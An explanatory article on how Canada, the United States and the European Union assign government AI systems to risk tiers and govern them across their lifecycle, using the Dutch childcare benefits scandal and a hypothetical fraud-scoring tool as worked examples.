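# Risk-based, lifecycle governance of government AI and human oversight of high-performance systems

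## What is risk-based, lifecycle governance of government AI?

Risk-based, lifecycle governance is a way for governments to control their own use of artificial intelligence. An agency assigns each of its AI systems to a risk tier based on how much harm using the system could do. The tier determines the agency's duties, such as testing, documentation, human supervision and a route of appeal. These duties apply throughout the system's lifecycle, from the first proposal until the agency retires the system. Canada, the European Union and the United States all have rules of this kind.

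Most government AI is mundane. For example, an official might ask a chatbot for a one-page summary of a sixty-page submission. If the summary leaves something out, the official can open the original and usually loses only a little time. Other uses affect people's lives much more. A benefits office may run every claim through a model that flags some as probably fraudulent. A family whose claim is flagged may wait months for its money or have to repay money it has already spent.

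The US federal government publishes an AI use case inventory. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies classed 445 as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) calculates that share as 12.3%. "High-impact" is the federal term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445, including a tool that summarises clinical data. That tool does roughly what the official's chatbot does, but presumably counts as high-impact because clinicians may act on the summary, which is why tiers are assigned to uses and not to types of software.

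The total is only a rough guide. It includes planned, pilot and retired uses and leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. It also understates everyday use, because the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that compiles the inventory, let agencies certify that they use many off-the-shelf commercial products instead of listing each one. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) still required a separate entry for anything high-impact. The growth figures are even less reliable, partly because sources use different counts for 2024. Government Executive reports a 105% rise from 1,757 uses, while Brookings reports a 69% rise from roughly 2,130. NASA's count also rose from 18 to 425 mainly because the agency changed what it reported.

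### Why government use is different

A bank may score loan applicants with software much like a benefits office's, but a rejected applicant can try another bank, whereas a parent who loses childcare benefit has no other tax authority to apply to. This difference is one of degree, since a borrower whom every bank rejects because of the same credit score has few alternatives either. The state can also compel people who have signed no contract with it, by demanding the data a model needs, clawing back money or detaining them.

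Because of that power, officials generally have stricter duties under public law than companies have under private law. An official who takes something away from a person must usually give reasons and a chance to respond. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), for instance, the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments. An opaque model can make both duties harder to meet. Brookings points out that an administrator can trace an ordinary database query step by step, while the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit may be hard to explain or even reproduce. An official who can't reconstruct why the system picked out a claim can't give the claimant real reasons or anything definite to contest.

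### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs. About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the national data protection authority, reported on it in 2020. For years the tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of these parents as fraudsters, stopped their benefit and demanded back what it had paid. One of its tools was a risk classification model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticised the model as discriminatory, and parliament asked for details. The finance ministry then described how the model worked (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021).

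Staff built the model in 2013 from applications that colleagues had checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. Every month, just before payment, it scored each application for childcare or rent benefit from 0 to 1 for the risk of errors. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Inputs for childcare benefit included income, existing benefit debts, the number of children and the distance between home and childcare. They also included whether the applicant held Dutch nationality, and not holding it raised the score. The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

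Each month, staff manually checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. They saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They asked applicants for documents, and until the end of 2019 they applied the law strictly. If some information was missing, or a parent had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid, an official could stop the benefit and reclaim it, as the Ministerie van Financiën (2022) later acknowledged. In the same letter, the ministry admitted that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those selected. It also admitted that officials had passed the scores to fraud investigators, which it had denied to parliament four months earlier. The model scored the risk of error, not fraud, but in practice officials confused the two.

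Parents fell into debt, couples divorced and authorities took children from their families, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law") presents the findings of a parliamentary inquiry, which concluded that the cabinet, parliament and the courts had all failed these people. The highest administrative court did not begin to weigh whether repayments were proportionate until 2019, according to Verfassungsblog (2021), and the scandal later brought down the government of Mark Rutte.

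According to the government's answers to parliamentary questions in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the state had recognised 43,753 victims by the end of 2025, each entitled to at least €30,000, and had spent about €6.9 billion on the recovery operation. The number of victims is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven insiders and internal documents, reported that at least 20,000 of these parents were not victims, because the tax authority had sent them the letters it was thought to have skipped. In a letter from the Ministerie van Financiën (2026), the state secretary called that account incorrect and incomplete, saying that the records show that a standard letter went out but not whether or how the parent replied. The state secretary also refused to reassess the files, so the question will probably stay open, and 43,753 is best read as the number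 of people the state accepted as victims.

The model caused less of this than many accounts of the scandal imply. Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits agency, counted nearly 93,000 applications that the model had selected, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. But of the roughly 80,000 people behind those applications, only about 5,500 were also recognised victims. They make up very roughly one in eight of the 43,753 recognised victims (the two counts come from different dates), so most victims were harmed in some other way.

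The agency also compared sampled files and found no sign that staff treated people selected by the model more harshly than people selected by other checks. This offers little reassurance, because staff treated both groups harshly and the model affected who was more likely to be treated that way. In the childcare files, 221 people selected by the model had failed to answer a request for documents in full, and staff sent a reminder to only 71 of them. In the comparison group, they sent one to 14 out of 197.

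Australia had a similar case in the same decade, when its Robodebt scheme used automation to raise unlawful welfare debts. The risk also persists in the Netherlands, where the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission on discrimination, finds that public bodies increasingly use data-driven profiling to choose whom to check.

### What tiers and the lifecycle each add

Governments sort AI systems into risk tiers because agencies have few people who can test them properly. If an agency with hundreds of AI uses put every summarising tool through the full procedure, a benefits model would get the same thin attention as everything else. Sorting by possible harm lets the agency concentrate on the uses that could seriously harm someone. But much depends on the sorting, since a system placed in too low a tier escapes most of the duties. The Dutch model could easily have been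 placed too low. Nominally, it only chose which files an official would open, and whether that counts as high-risk depends on how a government defines its tiers.

Lifecycle governance covers a system's proposal, purchase or design, testing, deployment, monitoring, change and retirement. Between stages there can be a gate, where a named official must approve, change or stop the project. Before deployment, the agency typically writes an impact assessment, a structured account of whom the system could harm, how badly, and what the agency will do about it. Governance continues after deployment because harms can also develop later.

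Much of what went wrong with the Dutch model developed later. The agency kept retraining it on new examples, including applications the model itself had selected, so an official's wrongful correction could presumably become training data. The weights and the set of indicators changed, and the scores came to be used in fraud investigations as well. The agency's evaluations during those years covered the model's technical workings, the handling of cases and the proceeds, but the Ministerie van Financiën conceded in its 2021 letter that officials had not thought enough about the model's purpose or its output as a whole. The managers shut the model down in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law. Among other gaps, it lacked an adequate impact assessment. They adopted one eight months later, in March 2021.

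Checking earlier who was being selected would very likely have exposed the skew towards poor, single and foreign applicants, but it would not have softened the law that let officials reclaim a benefit over a small gap. Governing a model well can't fix the policy it is used to carry out, and in the Dutch case that policy caused most of the harm.

### Where people come in

For the higher tiers, governments usually require human oversight, meaning that people with authority, knowledge and time can understand, correct, override or stop the system. The two main forms are human in the loop, where a person must act before each output takes effect, and human on the loop, where the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) reserves the second form for low-risk systems, but one of its examples is financial fraud detection,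 where a false alarm can lock people out of their money. It is safer to use the terms only to describe the person's role and to treat the level of risk separately.

The Dutch model shows how hard the labels can be to apply. An official made every decision about entitlement, so a human was in the loop. But selection alone delayed a new applicant's first payment, sometimes for months, and no official had to act first.

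Oversight is harder to justify and carry out when an AI system performs well. A high-performance AI system matches or beats trained staff at its task, and the term includes general-purpose models that staff use for many tasks. It is impossible to tell from the Dutch model's record whether it met this standard. Its 60 to 70% rate of reduced or stopped benefits is not clear evidence of accuracy, because the officials who made those corrections were applying rules that counted even a trivial gap as an error.

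Someone also has to decide which tier a system belongs in and whether the agency has done what that tier requires. In self-assessment, the agency decides this about its own system. The figure of 445 high-impact uses comes from self-assessment, since each US agency labels its own systems, and the inventories contain errors. The alternative is independent review by people who did not build, buy or run the system, although they may work for the same agency.

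### A short history

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, is the oldest of the main schemes. The United States followed with an executive order in December 2020, which led to the federal inventory, and a statute in December 2022. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, includes both in its chronology. The EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, entered into force in August 2024 and binds private companies as well as public bodies. In March 2024, OMB issued a memorandum on how federal agencies should govern their AI. President Trump ordered its revision in January 2025, and OMB replaced it that April with memorandum M-25-21. Brookings finds that the new administration kept many of its predecessor's structures, including the inventories.

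## How is a government system assigned to a risk tier?

Canada, the United States and the European Union assign systems to tiers in different ways, so the same tool can end up in a different tier under each. Canadian departments fill in a questionnaire and add up points. US agencies ask whether an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects. The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its use is on a list of sensitive uses, unless an exception applies.

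### Canada: adding up points

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. An administrative decision is one an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a permit or benefit. Before using such a system, a department must complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

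The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a scored questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information, carry the most risk points (55), followed by questions about the impact on people and the environment (52). The remaining risk questions cover the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

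Oddly, under this weighting the severity of harm can't by itself put a system in the upper half of the scale. A system with the maximum score for impact and type of decision, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 of 169 points, or 36%, which is only the second of four levels. In practice, a system that can badly hurt people will nearly always score points for personal data too.

To find the level, the department adds up its risk points, which gives the raw impact score. It then adds up its mitigation points, earned for steps such as consulting outside groups, keeping audit trails and completing a privacy assessment. If it has at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Finally, it calculates the result as a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26 to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75% is Level III (high) and anything above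 that is Level IV (very high).

Suppose a system has 95 risk points. That is 56% of 169, so it belongs in Level III. The department needs at least 62 mitigation points to qualify for the 15% deduction, since 80% of 77 is 61.6. The deduction would lower the score to 95 × 0.85 = 80.75, or 48% of 169, and move the system to Level II.

Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a human must make the final decision at Level III, the department's most senior official must approve the system, and staff must complete training courses. At Level II, the system may decide without direct human involvement, that approval is not needed, and staff need only documentation. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, but human involvement still varies by level.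 The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires review by experts outside the project only from Level II upwards.

The deduction can move a system from Level III to Level II if its raw score is between about 86 and 99. A system that receives the deduction reaches Level IV only if it scores at least about 150 of the 169 risk points. It is reasonable to reward mitigation, since a system with good records and a working appeal route is probably less dangerous, and the reward gives departments a reason to provide both. But under this formula, points for a privacy assessment can help remove the requirement for a human decision-maker, and the assessment is a poor substitute for one.

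Departments may also earn some of those points for things they have only promised to do. They complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. In the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), the design version of a question about consultation is whether the department *will* engage with various groups, and the later version is whether it *has*. The second assessment should catch plans that were not carried out, but by then the first has already guided the design.

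The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on risk questions it gives a lower score to a department that knows less about its system. If the department in the example couldn't answer questions that would have added 11 points, its raw score would be 84, just under 50%, and the system would be Level II without any deduction. The 2025 wording offers "unsure" as an answer to a few questions, including whether the training data is biased. Giving unknown answers to risk questions the *highest* score would be a simple fix, and would give departments a reason to find out.

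Raw scores from different years aren't comparable either. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had only 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one employment insurance tool list a raw score of 30 and Level I. The *Results* for another, which picks out claims whose recalculation is likely to change the benefit, list a raw score of 27 but Level II. The most likely explanation is that the two departments' forms had different maximum scores.

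### The United States: "a principal basis"

The US has no points and no middle tier. A use is either high-impact or it isn't. The definition is in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum known as M-25-21. AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

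- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

An agency therefore has to judge whether the decision matters enough and whether the AI's output plays a large enough part in it. It is usually obvious that a decision on someone's housing benefit matters. The output's part is much harder to judge, and OMB doesn't define "principal basis" or say how much weight is enough. The wording "a principal basis" suggests that a decision can have more than one, so an output could count even if the official also relied on other evidence.

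OMB also presumes 15 categories of use to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, risk assessments of asylum seekers, decisions on federal benefits, the detection of benefit fraud, and federal hiring and firing. The presumption covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action in one of those categories. Being on the list largely establishes that the decision matters, but the AI's role in it still has to be determined.

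An agency can rebut the presumption without outside approval. An official who concludes that a listed use doesn't meet the definition sends the reasons in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, a post every agency must fill. The Chief AI Officer can overrule the official at any time and must give OMB the document on request. The agency must also publish a summary of the determination and its justification, as far as the law allows.

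In a footnote, OMB explains that a listed use might not be high-impact if the AI is part of a decision process but its output isn't actually a principal basis for the decision. OMB also states that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency has to show that the official's work affects the basis for the decision, not just that the official signs it. The memorandum contains little guidance on how to show this.

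### How much turns on those words

On August 27, 2026, OPM, the government's central personnel office, tried to fill this gap for one of the listed categories. Its memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) advises agencies on when AI in hiring is high-impact. OPM wanted agencies to use more AI in hiring. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, its chief information officer, Adam Starr, complained that agencies were "overly cautious" and often treated any AI in hiring as high-impact, while the average hire took 87 days.

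OPM asks what actually justifies the decision. In its view, an AI output generally isn't a principal basis if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI-assisted result. The output is a principal basis if the official merely ratifies it, even when the official's signature is on the form.

Under OPM's reading, a tool that summarises each applicant's résumé and compares it with the minimum qualifications for a job is generally not high-impact if the official bases the decision on a review of the underlying documents, but it is high-impact if the official approves the summaries without opening those documents. OPM applies this reasoning even to AI that scores and ranks candidates, which can stay out of the higher tier if every score traces back to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers, and an official can check how the score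 was produced. OPM allows the official to check this "in summary form", which seems hard to reconcile with independent review.

The test is better than one that requires only a signature, which any agency could satisfy by adding a button. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, said the clear instructions were generally a positive step. But Anex-Ries objected that a tool can strongly affect who gets a job and still escape the safeguards, and said many agencies had already reasoned this way in their inventories.

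That objection seems right, because a summary affects what an official looks for in a file, even when the official does open it.

An agency classifies a tool before using it, but can only find out afterwards whether officials review the files independently. Until then, the classification rests on a description of how people are supposed to work. OPM recognises part of this problem. It wants agencies to check the accuracy of outputs by sampling, and its model wording commits the agency to revisit the classification if audits show that the review isn't working. But a tool outside the high-impact tier is also exempt from OMB's requirements for testing before deployment, an impact assessment and ongoing monitoring, which are the most likely ways to discover that officials have stopped opening the files.

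Large time savings are also a warning sign. An official who reads every application in full saves little time by also having a summary. A tool can save some time without replacing real review, for example by pointing to the right page of a long file, but if it cuts the work by nine-tenths, the official is probably relying on it instead of reviewing the file. An agency could test this by giving officials a sample of files without the AI's output and comparing their decisions with those made using it.

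The memo gives OPM's opinion, developed in consultation with OMB, but agencies still make their own determinations. M-25-21 prevails wherever it conflicts with the memo.

### The European Union: a list with exceptions

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans a few practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. The next tier is high-risk systems, to which most of the Act's duties apply. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. For government, the more important route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

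The entries are fairly specific. For example, the one on public benefits covers AI intended for use by public authorities, or on their behalf, to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential assistance and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions:

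- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of work a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating or indexing a file.

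A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise qualify for one of these exceptions. Profiling, a term the Act borrows from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour.

"Materially influencing" resembles the American "principal basis" standard but is probably easier to meet. A summary that leads an official to examine one applicant more closely could materially influence the outcome without being a principal basis for it.

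The Act also assigns classification to a different party, the provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under their own name. The provider decides whether an exception applies and must document the reasons. An agency that builds its own tool is the provider, but one that buys a tool gets its classification from the vendor, which has a commercial interest in the lighter tier.

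### One fraud tool under all three methods

Suppose a benefits agency has a model much like the Dutch one, except that it scores how likely each claim is to be fraudulent. Officials check the highest-scoring claims by hand, and the agency withholds payment on them until the check is finished.

In Canada, the tool is clearly covered. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists estimating the probability of fraud as an example, and a system counts even if an officer makes the final decision. The tool's level is less clear because it depends on how officials answer a questionnaire. The questions cover whether the clients belong to disadvantaged groups, how long the effects could last, how reversible they are and how badly a wrongful selection could hurt someone. An official who imagines a delayed payment may answer that the effects last for months, while one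 who knows the Dutch case may answer years. If the answers add up to 95 points, the tool is Level III, or Level II with enough mitigation.

In the US, fraud detection is on OMB's list, so the agency has to decide whether the score is a principal basis for a decision or action. The score is the only basis for holding up the payment, so high-impact is the better classification. OPM's hiring memo supports this reading by analogy, because OPM treats delaying a job offer as affecting a person's access to employment, and delaying a benefit surely affects a family's access to the money. But an agency that looks only at the final decision could argue that the score merely selects a file and that the official's check of the documents justifies any cut. It could then conclude that the system is not high-impact and still have followed the procedure correctly.

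In the EU, the tool is very likely high-risk. It profiles people by evaluating them from their personal data, so no exception is available. The agency's remaining argument would be that the tool isn't on the list because it doesn't evaluate eligibility. That argument is weak because the tool's purpose is to find claims to reduce or revoke, though a provider might make it by describing the tool as merely managing the office's workload.

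| | Canada | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the tier | Points for risk, less a deduction for mitigation | Effect of the decision and the AI's part in it | A list of uses, with exceptions |
| Who classifies | The department | The agency | The provider, often a vendor |
| Effect of having a human decide | The system is still covered | Can take the tool out of the tier if the review is independent | No way out if the system profiles people |
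| The fraud tool | Level II or III | High-impact on the better reading, but open to rebuttal | Very likely high-risk |

For this tool, the European method gives the firmest answer because it depends least on predictions about how officials will behave. But its list can miss harmful uses that nobody thought to include. The American definition can cover a new use as soon as it appears, and Canada's questionnaire can reflect differences between two fraud tools that the European list would treat alike. Both, however, leave more to the judgment of the agency that wants to use the tool.

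### Tiers based on capability

All three methods depend on what an agency does with a system. Another method is to classify a system by how capable its underlying model is, and lawmakers have mostly used computing power as a proxy for capability. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, secure it and report serious incidents. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, attaches safety duties to systems that exceed a threshold, set by decree at 10²⁶ operations, and meet other conditions.

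Both laws also classify systems by use, the EU through Annex III and South Korea through its category of high-impact AI for sensitive uses. These categories cover risks that a computing threshold can miss. A model that scores benefit claims might need less than a billionth of the computing power in either law's threshold and still push thousands of families into debt. Conversely, a very powerful model might help someone break into computer networks even if government offices use it only to tidy up meeting notes. Restricting the offices' uses wouldn't reduce that danger, so capability rules mostly apply to the developer.

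Computing power is also a rough measure of capability. Better training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations, and a trained model can often do better on a hard task when given more time to work on it. A fixed threshold will therefore miss some capable models and may include others that newer, smaller models have surpassed. It is also almost useless for deciding how a benefits office should treat its claimants.

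### When one model has many uses

Assigning tiers by use works best when a system does only one task. Before a fraud model could assess asylum claims, someone would have to find new data, rebuild the model and probably get a budget. But an employee can switch a general-purpose chatbot from one task to the other just by pasting in a different document.

The official in the previous section uses a chatbot to summarise a long submission. If a colleague gives the same chatbot a claimant's file and asks whether the claimant seems to qualify, that use could belong in a much higher tier, even though the software and the contract are the same. The Government of Canada's examples also distinguish between uses. Its directive doesn't cover summarising an unclassified news article for colleagues, but it does cover summarising a client's information so that an officer can determine eligibility.

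On paper, all three schemes cover such a change. Canada requires a new assessment when an agency uses an existing system to deliver a different service. OMB counts a significant change in a system's purpose as a "significant modification", which should prompt reassessment. If someone later applies statistics about past hiring to an identifiable person, OPM's hiring memo treats that as a new use. Under the EU AI Act, an agency that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties.

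A new use of AI can be assigned to a tier only if somebody notices it. An employee who asks a chatbot about a claimant's eligibility may think of it as getting a quick second opinion, and since no project starts, nobody fills in a form. M-25-21 did require agencies to develop policies on acceptable uses of generative AI. A clear rule against asking a chatbot about eligibility would help, but it would still depend on thousands of employees remembering it when they are busy.

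Classifying the chatbot instead by the most consequential thing anyone might do with it would put nearly every general-purpose tool in the top tier and again spread the agency's few testers thinly, which tiers are meant to prevent. Controlling which tools can open case files is more practical. If the general chatbot can't open claimants' records, and a separate, assessed tool can, most employees will use the assessed tool for casework because it is easier. Some will still paste records into the chatbot, so the agency would also need to check a sample of the chatbot's logs.

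### What the schemes leave out

Some systems have no risk tier because the rules don't cover them. The largest gap is national security. M-25-21 doesn't apply to AI in national security systems, and the intelligence agencies don't have to follow its rules on high-impact AI. The EU AI Act excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Canada's directive also excludes national security systems, although the government advises departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow as much of the directive as they safely can. Secrecy might be a reason not to publish an assessment of such a system, but it isn't a reason to skip the assessment. Both Canada and the US have separate policies or advice for some of these systems.

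All three schemes largely exclude research, but they differ on trials involving real people. These trials can do the same harm as a deployed system, such as causing a family to lose a month's benefit. In Canada, a pilot is covered if its outputs contribute to decisions about actual clients. In the US, a pilot can be exempt from the minimum safeguards if it is small and short, the Chief AI Officer certifies it, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable.

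The definition of AI creates another gap. OMB excludes systems that follow only human-written rules. Canada's directive can cover these if they replace or assist an official's judgment, but not if they merely perform calculations or apply clear legal criteria. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised many of its debts through simple arithmetic, averaging people's annual income across the year. It would probably fall outside the American definition. The Canadian directive would cover it if the averaging counted as a judgment about what someone had earned, but not if it counted as a mere calculation.

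Some gaps depend on which institution runs the system. M-25-21 binds US federal agencies, but states run unemployment insurance and handle many other benefit claims. Canada's directive covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the Canada Child Benefit and is excluded by its founding law. If the agency built a model like the one the Dutch tax authority used on childcare claims, the directive wouldn't require it to fill in the questionnaire.

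## What must an agency do at each stage of a system's life?

The fraud tool from the previous section scores benefit claims, and the agency withholds payment on the riskiest until an official has checked them. If the agency has put the tool in its higher tier, it has duties from the first proposal until it switches the tool off. At several points, someone should be able to refuse to let the tool go ahead.

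Australia sets out the stages most explicitly. Its Digital Transformation Agency, which makes technology policy for the federal government, published an AI technical standard in 2025 that covers design, data, training, evaluation, integration, deployment, monitoring and decommissioning. Under the agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, whose second version took effect in December 2025, government bodies must name officials accountable for AI, give each covered use an owner, keep an internal register, and assess the impact of uses that meet certain criteria, such as materially influencing administrative decisions. The fraud tool would qualify. Many of these duties phase in over a year or more, so it is too early to say how well they work.

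The American, Canadian and European rules mostly list duties by subject, but the duties fall at roughly the same stages.

### Deciding whether to use AI

At the start, the managers of the benefits programme decide whether to use a model. They need to know how much money the agency pays out in error, how much of that is fraud, and how many errors the existing checks catch. If most errors come from a confusing question about income, rewriting the form will probably do more good than a model that flags people who misunderstood the question.

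The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many US state leaders skip the question of whether to use AI and go straight to how to introduce it. Formal rules do little to prevent this. OMB requires an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with the agency's existing process and considers the effects of not using AI. But the agency only has to finish the assessment before deployment, and by then it may have signed a contract and told its minister or Congress about the expected savings.

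Canada intervenes earlier. It requires a department to complete its first Algorithmic Impact Assessment at the start of design and to consult its lawyers while the project is still a concept. A lawyer who had seen the Dutch tax authority's list of inputs in 2013 could have objected to the use of nationality before anyone built the model. An agency should end a project at this point if the project has no legal basis, or if the agency would have no measure for telling later that the tool had failed.

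### Buying or building the tool

If an agency buys the tool, the contract determines much of what the agency can do later. The programme's managers and the contracting officer therefore make decisions about testing and monitoring, even if they don't realise it.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviews 13 AI purchases at four US agencies, along with 44 contracts and agreements. In one case, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted AI to help draft plans for reducing the damage from natural disasters. Officials could not award a new contract in time for their deadlines, so they used an existing one. This limited the AI terms they could add, so they couldn't require the vendor to test the system after the award. An agency that bought its fraud tool this way would have to monitor the tool without any right to the vendor's help.

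The deadlines are a problem. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a conventional contract can take two years to award, and by then the product is no longer new. Staff on the department's Automated Decision Support project, which is meant to speed up benefits, also struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too little technical expertise. These are officials' own accounts from a sample that doesn't represent the whole government, but all five agencies GAO interviewed reported a shortage of experts.

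Agencies sometimes acquire AI without deciding to. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's purchasing, bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a customer service chatbot that GSA hadn't asked for. That chatbot is fairly harmless, but a claims-processing vendor could add a fraud score in the same way, and the agency would skip every stage up to deployment. Contracts could prevent this by requiring vendors to keep new AI features off until the agency approves them.

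A separate US memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, tells agencies to work out early whether a purchase is likely to support a high-impact use, so that they can tell vendors what documentation they must supply. Canada's directive reserves the government's right to test proprietary systems, or let outsiders test them, for audits and investigations. An agency should not sign with a vendor that refuses access for testing, notice of updates or usable records, because after signing it can usually get these only by paying for them, if at all.

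### Checking the data and testing

Before launch, the project's technical staff have to show that the data suit the task and that the tool works. OMB wants the impact assessment to summarise the data used to build and run the system, including any information about legally protected groups. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendments the government adopted in June 2025, calls for departments to check the training data and the data that go into the running system.

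Accurate data can still mislead. A fraud model learns from past investigations, which record errors only among people officials chose to investigate. If officials checked single parents twice as often as couples, they will have found more errors among single parents even if both groups make errors at the same rate. Investigating a random sample of claims would give a fairer picture, but it would take staff time and subject some honest people to pointless checks.

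Testing for bias also requires knowing who belongs to which group. In July 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act to let organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, in more circumstances to detect and correct bias. They may do so only where other data won't work, and they must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The amendment helps providers of high-risk systems meet an existing duty to look for bias. It permits agencies that only use such systems to process sensitive data for this purpose, but doesn't require them to.

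The Canadian draft adds accuracy and human rights to a testing duty that previously mentioned only bias and other unfair influences on outcomes. The Government of Canada confirms in its summary that the final amendments strengthened testing, though their wording may differ from the draft.

OMB requires tests that reflect real use. An agency without access to the vendor's code or model can query the system and examine its answers, or send test data to the vendor and get the results back. The second option is risky because a vendor that has seen the test cases can tune its product to them. According to GAO's summary, M-25-22 says that the vendor should not have access to the data an agency uses for independent evaluation. An agency should therefore run the tests itself where it can, and otherwise use new cases for each test.

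Agencies also need large test sets, because finding no bias in a small test is weak evidence that a tool is unbiased. Suppose an agency tests its tool on 1,000 honest claims, 100 of them from people of one minority, and the tool wrongly flags 5% of all the claims. Even if the tool is no more likely to flag the minority's claims than anyone else's, it could easily flag anywhere from one to nine of those 100 by chance. The agency might therefore treat ten or more as a warning sign. But if the tool's true error rate for the minority is 10%, twice the average, the test will miss the problem about 45% of the time.

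Officials at NIST, the US standards institute, told GAO that well-defined universal tests for AI don't yet exist because the systems vary so much, so each agency has to set its own pass mark for its system. It should do so before it sees the results, because staff who have worked on a project for a year will be tempted to accept almost any score.

### Approving the launch

Before a US agency deploys an AI system, someone in the agency who wasn't involved in development reviews the impact assessment, and an official then signs to accept the risk. OMB requires that the official see the reviewer's comments but gives the reviewer no veto. It also tells agencies to place the power to accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to give it to officials responsible for what the AI is meant to achieve. Those officials know the programme best, but the tool would also help them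 meet their own targets, and the official who accepts the risk of a fraud tool may well have promised the savings it is meant to deliver.

Canadian departments repeat the impact assessment before launch and publish the results. Under the draft amendments, a senior official must also approve a summary of how the system's use is fair, effective and transparent, and send it to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat before launch. This gives someone outside the department notice of the launch, though the draft doesn't require the Secretariat's approval. Higher-tier systems also need peer review.

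Under Article 27, a public body in the EU must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it uses most kinds of listed high-risk system. The assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, who could be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if things go wrong. The European Commission's *Article 27* adds that the body must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. The body must update the assessment when the facts change, and may rely on an earlier one in similar cases.

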